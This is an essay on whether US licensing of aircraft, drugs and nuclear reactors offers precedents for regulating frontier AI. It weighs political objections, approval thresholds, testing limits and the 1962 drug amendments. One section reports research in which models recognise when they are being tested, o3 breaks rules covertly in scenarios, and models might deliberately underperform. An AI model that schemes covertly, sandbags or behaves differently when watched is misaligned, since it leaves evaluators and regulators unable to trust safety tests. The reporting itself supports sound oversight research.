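# Aviation, drug and nuclear licensing as precedents for overseeing frontier AI

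## The argument from precedent and the three licensing systems

In the United States, a company may not carry passengers in a new type of airliner, sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor without a federal agency's permission. Licensing is a rule that makes an activity or product unlawful until a public authority permits it. It differs from registration, where the authority only receives a notice, and from liability, where courts deal with harm after it has happened. Approval regulation is a stricter form of licensing in which the firm must run required tests and the regulator decides based on the results. The rules for medicines are the clearest example.

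Since 2023, scientists, executives and officials have proposed similar licensing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. Much of the resistance has concerned power, especially who would hold the licences and which firms could afford to get them. Advocates commonly answer by pointing to the licensing of aircraft, medicines and reactors.

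### The charge and the reply

A licence gives an official a veto over a product. The official can benefit without using it, because a firm that needs permission for every new model has good reason to stay friendly with whoever is in office. Leverage over a drug reaches one product, but leverage over a general-purpose model extends to speech and many other industries, because the model writes prose, answers political questions and does office work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects pre-release vetting to bring politicisation, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture (when firms steer their regulator towards their own interests). Its analysts think officials are especially likely to retaliate against a product that can create expressive content.

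The second half of the charge concerns incumbents, the firms already established when a rule takes effect. Some application costs are the same for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million, and the large company also has the engineers whom the regulator will consult when it writes the tests. Critics pointed to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in May 2023 asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reprints his testimony in its study of proposals for an "FDA for AI", named after the Food and Drug Administration. Such a request from an industry leader invites suspicion, although a threshold of this sort would have applied to OpenAI among the first and exempted most small developers. However,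 it would also have applied to any small developer as soon as it became a serious rival.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, policy analysts who oppose AI licensing, argue in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that it would also harm the public. They expect pre-market approval to cause technological stagnation and end the United States' lead in computing.

The reply starts from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), which discusses requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one, and notes that such requirements are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. In its strongest form, the argument is that American officials have for decades held the powers that critics fear. They could ground a Boeing aircraft or refuse a Pfizer application, yet the country kept holding contested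 elections, its courts kept hearing complaints against agencies, and new drug companies kept appearing. Flying also became remarkably safe. If requiring permission for dangerous products led to domination by the state or by a few firms, the effects should be visible in the United States by now. Nor does declining to license disperse power over AI, which stays with the handful of companies able to build the models.

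Cato's analysts reject this reply's conclusion but provide some of its best support. They grant that the FDA has an established process, tied to technical grounds and specific risks, which brings due process, some predictability and congressional oversight. They complain that current AI policy has none of these. So even committed opponents of licensing distinguish permission under a statute from permission by private negotiation, and they consider private negotiation worse.

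The reply contains four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

- Licensing was compatible with democracy. The test is whether presidents or legislators used safety permissions to reward friends and punish enemies, and whether anybody stopped them.
- It was compatible with competition. This is a matter of who entered the market and who left. The industries already differ here, since Boeing and Airbus build nearly all large airliners while hundreds of companies develop medicines.
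- It was compatible with innovation, which one can judge by the number of new products and by how long they took to arrive.
- It bought safety. Here the relevant quantity is the harm that would have occurred without the licence, less the harm from useful products that came late or never came.

An agency could be perfectly honest and still keep newcomers out. It could also admit newcomers freely and catch few dangerous products.

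### The three agencies

Aviation has the oldest of the three licensing systems. Congress gave the Commerce Department power to certify aircraft and pilots in the Air Commerce Act of 1926 and reorganised the system in the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, passed two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's finding that a design meets the safety rules, and then a production certificate to build copies of it. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and airlines, pilots and mechanics need certificates of their own.

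Medicines came under federal law earlier but under licensing later. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt with adulterated and mislabelled products already on sale. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within a fixed period, the manufacturer could sell the drug. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required manufacturers to wait for the FDA's explicit approval and to provide evidence that the drug works. Manufacturers now need permission before the first trials in people and again before sale. Permission to sell covers a stated indication, meaning a disease and a group of patients.

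Nuclear licensing developed in the opposite direction, from a state monopoly to licensed private companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved reactors for the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run them with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was also responsible for promoting the industry. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 separated the two roles, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing when it opened in January 1975. A utility can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or for one combined licence that covers both.

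| Agency | Main permissions | Usual length of review |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Type certificate for a design; further certificates for production, for each aircraft and for the airline | Five to nine years for a new type, by the agency's own estimate |
| FDA | Clearance for first human trials; approval for sale | 30 days before trials; then a target of ten months, or six for priority drugs, after a 60-day filing stage for new active ingredients |
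| NRC | Construction permit and operating licence, or a combined licence | About four years for the combined licences of the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in Georgia (2008 to 2012); a 2025 executive order called for an 18-month limit |

These periods cover different stages of the process. The FAA's runs while the manufacturer is still designing and flight-testing the aircraft. The FDA's ten months begin after the trials are over, so they exclude years of work that the agency required and the company paid for. The FDA's figure therefore makes licensing look quicker than the FAA's does, and people can quote whichever suits their case, so a proposal for AI needs to specify which period it means.

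### Who has invoked the precedents

The AI Now Institute traces the idea to 2017, the year Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms* was published. The idea came before Congress in May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying at the same hearing as Altman, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide deployment. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper two months later.

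In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit old vulnerabilities in widely used software. The next month, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which models would be released to the public after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reported the remark alongside figures on the government's capacity to assess model safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models by agreement with their developers, had carried out 40 evaluations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, counted about 30 staff at the center and $30 million in funding since 2024.

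Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, has made the fullest use of the comparison. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported his call for FDA-style approval on 8 October. In a later Guardian interview, quoted at length in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Hinton wanted companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. In his view, the world had treated thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, the other way, by releasing it first and suing afterwards. Tom's Guide took him to mean a federal agency, while Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that dates the interview to 3 November, described an international authority.

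These people did not all borrow the same idea. Altman wanted the agency to license a developer's effort and to be able to revoke that licence, while Marcus wanted a review before wide deployment. Hassett spoke of models "proven safe", but the FDA does not quite require that of drugs. It approves chemotherapy that injures many of the patients who take it, because the benefit outweighs the harm. Hinton's test of more good than harm is closer to actual drug law, but it is far harder to apply to a product with no stated use. In these remarks, Hassett and Hinton both offered the FDA as a model of caution, not as evidence that licensing leaves democracy and competition intact, so their endorsements do little to answer the charge about power.

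### The legal position in December 2026

No federal law requires a licence to develop or release an AI model. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets no separate period before release to the public. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the original proposal was for 90 days, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness.

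Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. So within a month of Hassett's interview, the administration had formally disavowed the legal mechanism central to the FDA's drug licensing, mandatory approval before sale.

Practice may differ from the disclaimer, which limits only the section that contains it and leaves every other federal power unchanged. By the Cato Institute's account, when Anthropic tried to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models after the order, the White House used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could see no workable way to comply short of shutting the models down, and Fable returned to the public only weeks later, after private talks with the White House. Cato's analysts call the result "a licensing system in disguise", and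 consider it worse than a formal process because nobody outside can inspect or dispute the decisions. Cato opposes pre-approval on principle, which may colour its account, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who welcome tougher rules, give much the same description in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

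That bill is one of several before Congress, and in early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could pass (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump, which does not create a permit that an official could refuse. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

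### What a precedent can prove

Cato says that vetting "will likely" lead to capture and politicisation, and individual exceptions do not refute a claim about likelihood. Answering it would require knowing how often licensing systems go wrong, and three examples that advocates picked because they are familiar cannot show that. The three agencies might well provide the single counterexample needed to refute the stronger claim that licensing must end in domination by officials or incumbents, but few critics go that far.

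Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, observed that earlier researchers had mostly chosen their case studies for AI by intuition. They instead searched systematically, scoring US federal agencies on five measures that included the number of restrictive terms in their regulations, the share of staff with doctorates and the fines they had imposed on S&P 500 companies. The three familiar agencies scored well overall, with the NRC at the 98th percentile, the FDA at the 97th and the FAA at the 96th. But the Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin, and several financial regulators also ranked above all three. On enforcement against powerful companies, the measure closest to the worry about incumbents, the FDA was at the 90th percentile, the FAA at the 78th and the NRC only at the 48th. The researchers warn against treating these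 scores as definitive rankings, and counting restrictive words is a crude measure. Still, other agencies would have been equally defensible choices as precedents.

Some of the cases that Anderljung and colleagues leave off their list, including broadcasting, would have helped the critics. Broadcasters in the United States need a federal licence, and in 1972 President Richard Nixon talked privately about making trouble for the Washington Post when its television stations' licences came up for renewal. Broadcast licences cover a medium of expression, so broadcasting is arguably a closer match to a language model than a reactor is.

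The records of the three agencies do not by themselves show what licensing caused. American democracy is older than all three, and its survival alongside them shows at most that they did not destroy it. Flying became safer under the FAA, but over the same decades airlines also adopted jet engines, radar and flight simulators, and they had their own reasons to avoid crashes. Evidence against licensing calls for the same caution. US utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered in the NRC's first thirty years, but it would be a mistake simply to blame the commission, because electricity demand, interest rates and construction costs also changed during that period.

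Better evidence comes from comparing the same industry before and after a new licensing statute, or the same product in two countries with different licensing decisions, because most other things stay the same. Hinton's example, thalidomide, is a comparison between countries. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957, and thousands of children there were born with deformities. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the applicant for more data, the drug never went on general sale in those years, and the number of affected births was small. That difference is hard to explain without the licence. But thalidomide is only one drug, famous because the delay turned out to be right, and the people who suffered because a good drug arrived late are much harder to find and count.

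## What an applicant must prove

Frances Kelsey's requests for more data on thalidomide had force only because the applicant could not sell the drug while she judged its application incomplete. The power to refuse is also of little use to an official who has no test results. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) treats this link between mandatory testing and a veto as the core of drug regulation, and two earlier economic models describe how it affects a firm's behaviour.

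### How a veto produces more testing

In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) imagine a firm with one product of uncertain quality. In each round the firm can drop the product, apply for approval, or run a test whose result everyone sees. If the regulator approves the product, the firm receives a payoff equal to the product's quality, *x*. The regulator's payoff is *x* − *k*, so it wants to approve only when it expects quality above *k*.

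Suppose, consistent with the model's assumptions, that a firm's existing knowledge is equivalent to ten trials with three successes, giving an expected quality of 0.30, and that *k* is 0.32. If costs are low, a firm free to sell would launch at once because its expected quality is above zero. Under the veto, it has to test first. One success raises the estimate to 4/11, or about 0.36, which is above *k*. A firm with a weaker product, starting from two successes in ten, needs two more in a row to exceed *k* (4/12, or about 0.33).

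The extra testing in this example comes entirely from the regulator's standard being higher than the firm's. Carpenter and Ting note that a regulator with a lower standard than the firm's would not need to impose hurdles. AI developers already test their models for their own reasons, so a licence would add evidence only where the regulator's standard was higher than theirs.

The regulator sees the test results but not the firm's private starting estimate, so it cannot distinguish a promising product from a weaker one when each has had one success. In the model, its veto can deter firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. Carpenter and Ting tested some of their predictions against 25 years of FDA decisions and found support for them, but those predictions concerned which firms' approved drugs turned out badly, so the results are not direct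 evidence that the veto increased testing.

A higher standard for approval can also reduce testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The firm continues its research until the evidence is strong enough for approval or so poor that more research is not worth the cost. Raising the standard makes the firm give up earlier, and some of the products it abandons are good.

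The regulator has an incentive to demand too much evidence, because it benefits from the information without paying for it. If it cannot commit to a standard in advance, it will keep asking for more, and firms that foresee this will drop products sooner. Henry and Ottaviani find that both the regulator and firms do better when the regulator commits to a somewhat more lenient standard before research starts. They liken the drug system after 1938 to the arrangement without commitment, and the system after 1962 to the one with it. An AI law that left the standard open until the test results were in would also leave the regulator uncommitted.

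Their third result supports critics of licensing. When research is expensive enough, or delay does enough damage, society can do better if the regulator may only accept or refuse the evidence the firm chooses to submit, and cannot demand more. The result depends on how much harm a bad approval would do, which the model treats as known and finite.

### The approval threshold

Suppose a regulator must decide today. Let *p* be the probability that the product is safe, *B* the benefit if it is safe and *H* the harm if it is not, with both measured in the same unit. Refusal counts as zero. The expected value of approval is then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive when

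*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Henry and Ottaviani call this point the myopic cutoff, because it leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence.

Suppose a product would save 1,000 lives if it is safe and kill 250 people if it is not. The regulator should approve it if the probability that it is safe exceeds 250/1,250, or 20%, even if it is probably unsafe. Doctors reason in roughly this way about experimental treatment for dying patients. If an unsafe product would kill 9,000 people, the threshold rises to 90%. At a million deaths it is 99.9%, and at a billion it is 99.9999%.

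As *H* grows without limit, the threshold approaches certainty, which no finite amount of testing can provide. If *H* is unknown, experts can agree that a model is 99% likely to be safe and still disagree about whether to approve it. If some put the harm at 9,000 lives and others at a billion, the first group should approve the model and the second should refuse. Further ordinary safety testing will not resolve the disagreement, because the two groups do not disagree about the test results.

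The regulator could average the estimates, but the largest one would dominate. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the estimate of a billion is correct adds a million lives to the expected harm and pushes the threshold to about 99.9%. Nobody has the data to say whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. Estimates of the benefits have the same problem. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can lower it as freely as someone who expects catastrophe can raise it. A legislature could set the ratio by law, but that would be a political judgement, because the tests cannot determine the ratio.

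### Medicines

Drug regulators can use such a threshold because they can roughly estimate both quantities. A firm tests a new drug first for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers (Phase I), and then for safety and effect in growing numbers of patients (Phases II and III). Approval usually depends on one or two large, late-stage "pivotal" trials. By convention, a pivotal trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would produce a result that favourable at most 2.5% of the time.

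The chance that an approved drug is useless differs from that 2.5% because it also depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. Suppose a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If half of 1,000 drugs work, 450 of them pass, and so do about 12 useless ones, so a drug that passes has a 97% chance of working. If only 100 work, 90 pass, along with about 22 useless ones, and the chance falls to 80%. Requiring a second successful trial would raise that 80% to over 99%, but would also reject nine more working drugs.

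Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated the error rate that would do least harm for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. They used American data on deaths and disability to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the convention. The FDA's usual standard was therefore too cautious for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, and the underlying mistake was to use one standard for every product. Their method needs a measured burden for each disease, and no comparable figures exist for the harms people fear from AI.

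The FDA already relaxes its standard in some cases, though without a formula. The notice for its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), allows somewhat greater uncertainty in certain critical settings, to be weighed against the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective therapy.

The number of pivotal trials the FDA expects is unsettled. The statute requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and officials generally read the plural as two trials. Since 1997 the law has also let them accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior colleague announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*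 (Prasad and Makary, 2026) acknowledged that a second trial cuts an inert substance's chance of a false success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But Prasad and Makary argued that companies now understand their drugs too well to be testing inert substances, while each extra trial costs $30 million to $150 million. In the terms of the example above, they were claiming that most drugs entering late trials work. That may be true of drugs with well-understood targets, and they reserved the right to demand a second trial where the mechanism is vague.

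Both men had left the agency by the end of May. The draft guidance followed in June and explains how firms in any disease area can rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence. However, the FDA labelled it "not for implementation", and it does not explicitly endorse a single-trial default, as Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) notes. The acting commissioner has since told Congress that two other journal articles by the pair were not agency policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*.

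Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals were most often supported by a single study. The statutory wording on effectiveness did not change during those years. An AI statute that required "adequate" evidence of safety would similarly let its regulator tighten or relax the standard without a vote in Congress.

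### Aircraft and reactors

Drug companies must prove that a product works, while aviation and nuclear regulators mainly want proof that something will not happen, and they express that standard as a frequency.

Under the FAA's rules for large airliners, each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause it. The agency's guidance defines "extremely improbable" as no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed that airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to have no more than one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the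 allowance equally among them, which gave each condition a limit of one in a billion hours.

Reactor designers use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as losing the outside electricity supply, and trace what happens if each safety system then works or fails. They estimate each system's failure rate from those of its pumps, valves and generators. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years and all its backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 outages. That sequence would then occur once in 30,000 years of operation. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core gives the core damage frequency, for which the NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000 reactor-years. The benchmark for a large early release of radioactive material is one in 100,000 reactor-years.

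The NRC's legal test is reasonable assurance of adequate protection, not these benchmarks. For most of its history, the agency has relied mainly on fixed design requirements. Applicants with new designs must also submit a risk assessment, and the agency's Part 53 framework gives these assessments a larger role.

Experience gives some reason to distrust the calculations. Five large power reactors have suffered core melts in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark. The comparison is rough, because it mixes designs and countries, and the NRC would never have licensed a reactor like Chernobyl's. But Fukushima illustrates a more general weakness in the calculations. Multiplying the failure rates of several generators assumes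 that they fail independently, but at Fukushima a single tsunami flooded nearly all of them.

### What testing cannot show

Regulators calculate these frequencies because they cannot measure them. If a product has a probability *f* of failing each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *f* is below some limit, the tester needs enough failure-free trials that a product failing at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − *f*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

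A trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers liver failure shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. If a million people take the drug, up to a thousand could still be harmed. An aircraft maker would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate a rate below one failure per billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with one aircraft flying day and night, or 34 years with ten thousand.

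Redundancy gets around the problem for many kinds of hardware. A manufacturer can show that a computer's components fail less than once in 100,000 hours by running a hundred units for about four months. If two such computers fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that having separate teams write separate versions would not solve the problem either. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as showing the reliability directly.

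Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and has watched it run for *t* hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. Anyone who claims a much higher chance must be relying on other knowledge, such as how engineers designed the program.

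For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the FAA accepts an industry standard called DO-178C, which does not specify a failure probability. Developers must trace the code to written requirements, run tests that exercise every decision in it and have independent people check much of the work. The FAA infers reliability from the quality of this process and from analysis of the design. The inference can be wrong. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter unwanted commands from a new flight-control function. The pilots of two flights, in 2018 and 2019, could not keep control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

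### AI evaluations as evidence

Most AI safety evaluations measure either what a model can do or what it tends to do. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its Claude Opus 4 model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. According to the company's system card, a report published with the model, participants with only internet access scored about 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored about 63%. The groups were small and the participants produced written plans, so the result is evidence that the model helps with planning, but it does not give *p*, the threshold's probability that somebody builds a weapon.

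Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having concluded that the model needed them. It explained that it had clearly ruled out the danger for earlier models but could not do so for this one. Like licensing, this approach required safety to be proven, but the company chose the test, the standard and the remedy.

For tendencies, the 3/*n* bound applies directly. Ten thousand test prompts without a dangerous answer would show that the failure rate is probably below three in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The bound also holds only if the test prompts resemble real use, and hostile users search for the requests that testers missed.

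Testers must also know what to look for. Drug reviewers usually do, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, because many medicines strain the liver and there are established ways to measure the damage. AI developers test mainly for a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control. A clean result on all of them is little evidence about harms that are not on the list. Drug trials can catch some unexpected harms because doctors record whatever goes wrong with a patient, whereas automated tests usually record only what their designers chose to score.

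A further difficulty, which drug trials do not face, is that an AI model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested can affect the results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their test scenarios fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's written reasoning also referred more often to being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear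 in ordinary use. By February 2026 the same problem had limited an outside review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but that the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little either way without substantial further work.

More test runs would not fix this, because the 3/*n* calculation assumes that each trial is a fair sample of later behaviour. Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is stronger, because a model that lacks an ability during testing will also lack it in use. But testers must still rule out deliberate underperformance and show that they tried hard enough to draw the ability out. This kind of evidence also eventually becomes unavailable as models improve, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.

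An AI regulator could, like aviation regulators, examine the design and the process as well. It could demand independent review, records of training and tests of the safeguards around a model. The rest of the aviation method is harder to copy. Engineers can trace a line of flight software to the requirement it serves and look up how often a valve sticks, but they cannot yet do either for the billions of numerical weights that determine a language model's answers. An applicant could therefore document its process in full and still be unable to submit a calculated accident frequency.

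## What the 1962 efficacy requirement did to new medicines

In 1962 Congress began requiring American drug companies to prove that new medicines worked, and economists have argued ever since about what patients gained and lost. Few licensing systems have tightened so abruptly, but the law's effects are hard to isolate because the thalidomide disaster that prompted it also changed how companies and doctors behaved.

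### How thalidomide changed the law

Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because of its prices. Critics said companies patented slight variants of existing drugs, promoted them with inflated claims and had replacements ready by the time doctors found out how little the drugs did. Kefauver wanted companies to prove their claims before sale, but he lacked the votes until newspapers reported that thalidomide had deformed babies in Europe. The law then passed unanimously. Wardell and Lasagna, two clinical pharmacologists who disliked it, wrote in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that it would almost certainly have failed without the thalidomide news.

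The efficacy requirement was a poor fit for the disaster that prompted it. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so an efficacy test would not have stopped it, and the FDA had already kept it off the market under the 1938 law. The gap was in the rules for trials. By 1962 about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in what the Embryo Project's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial.

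The Kefauver-Harris Amendments dealt with both problems. They required proof of efficacy and ended the rule that cleared a new drug automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or 180 if the agency extended the period. Before testing a drug in people, a company now had to send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trial, and the agency could change or stop the trial. Wardell and Lasagna conceded that this requirement had largely ended the practice of giving people new drugs after skimpy animal testing.

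Efficacy tests, supervised trials and an open-ended veto all arrived within a short time, so estimates of "the effect of 1962" measure their combined effect. This limits what anyone can learn about each change on its own.

Efficacy testing predated the 1962 law. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a council to examine drugs, and its Seal of Acceptance came to require evidence on toxicity and efficacy before a company could advertise in the association's journals. The AMA dropped the seal in 1955. Kefauver charged that it wanted the advertising money, and advertising income did rise afterwards, although it had been rising before. Wardell and Lasagna add that the work had become enormous and expensive. Whatever its motive, the AMA was a private body and could end the check when it chose. Seven years later Congress made a broader version compulsory.

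### Peltzman's estimate

Companies in the United States introduced about 41 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments and what the missing ones were worth.

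He assumed that companies want more drug formulas when the market grows, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, his equation was

new drugs = −2,990 + 471*X* + 46*P* − 0.67*N*

where *X* is the logarithm of prescriptions sold, *P* the logarithm of spending on doctors after inflation (both averaged over three years centred two years earlier, to allow for development time) and *N* the number of new formulas introduced since 1945. The coefficient on *N* means that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation accounted for 80% of the variation in those years. When Peltzman fed it the figures for the years after 1962, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than actually appeared.

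The decline began before the amendments passed, as defenders of the law could point out. New drugs fell from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before passage. Peltzman's answer was that his equation reproduces this fall without any change in the law, then predicts a recovery that did not happen. But the equation estimates four numbers from 15 annual observations and includes only measures of demand. If drugs had become harder to discover in the 1960s, he would have attributed the resulting shortfall to the amendments.

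A drop in the number of new drugs does not necessarily make medicine worse, since patients saved money if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman therefore estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. With a straight-line demand curve, this is half the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the actual price, multiplied by the quantity sold.

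Before the law, the highest price for a new drug was 1.87 times the price of older drugs in its class, the actual price was 1.20 times, and new drugs took 12.6% of sales in those classes. Half the price gap times that share is 4.2%, or $52 million a year in a market of about $1.2 billion. The same calculation for the later years gives $10 million, a loss of $42 million a year that would continue for as long as patients would have used the missing drugs. At a 10% interest rate, a permanent loss of $42 million a year has a present value of $420 million, and each year under the amendments added another loss of that size.

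Peltzman's analysis assumes that doctors were good judges of the drugs they prescribed, which Kefauver had denied. Peltzman argued that if advertising had fooled doctors, they would have abandoned many new drugs after a few years' experience. But the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 held 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. He also looked at hospitals, whose specialist committees should have been harder to fool. New drugs initially made up 5.6% of sales in hospitals, against 14.0% outside them, but the hospital share had risen to 11.8% after four years.

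Peltzman then tried a less generous assumption, counting as waste all spending on drugs the AMA doubted in its published evaluations, plus the extra cost of drugs that were no better than cheaper ones. On that basis, the amendments saved patients up to $139 million for each year's drugs, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing the bad ones. He estimated the lost benefits at $300 million to $400 million a year, added about $50 million because old drugs faced less price competition, and concluded that the amendments acted like a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

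Peltzman's own table supports the law more than his conclusion does. He put eight of the 80 AMA-evaluated drugs from 1960 to 1962 (10%) in his worst group, those with no proven effect in at least some uses, but only two of the 94 from 1964 to 1970 (2%). He gave this fall little weight because the difference across all his categories narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance and because the sums of money were small. With so few drugs, however, a real improvement could easily miss that standard.

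The estimate also leaves out unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs. Peltzman dealt with them in separate work and thought they increased the net loss. Their effect depends heavily on how often another thalidomide would have reached the market, which is hard to estimate from one disaster.

### Britain as a control

The FDA at first denied any important change, and its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the rate of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, replied that medical experts did not agree on which drugs were important and that most academic lists showed a decline. They also found that new chemical entities introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971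 made up 5.5%. Sales are an imperfect guide to medical value, but the decline in new drugs was evidently not limited to those that sold poorly.

Schmidt's better argument was that new drugs were also becoming rarer in England, France and Germany, which suggested to him that chemists everywhere had used up the easier discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott blamed the thalidomide disaster. He told the Senate that it would have made doctors warier of new drugs and companies slower to risk their reputations even if the FDA had done nothing.

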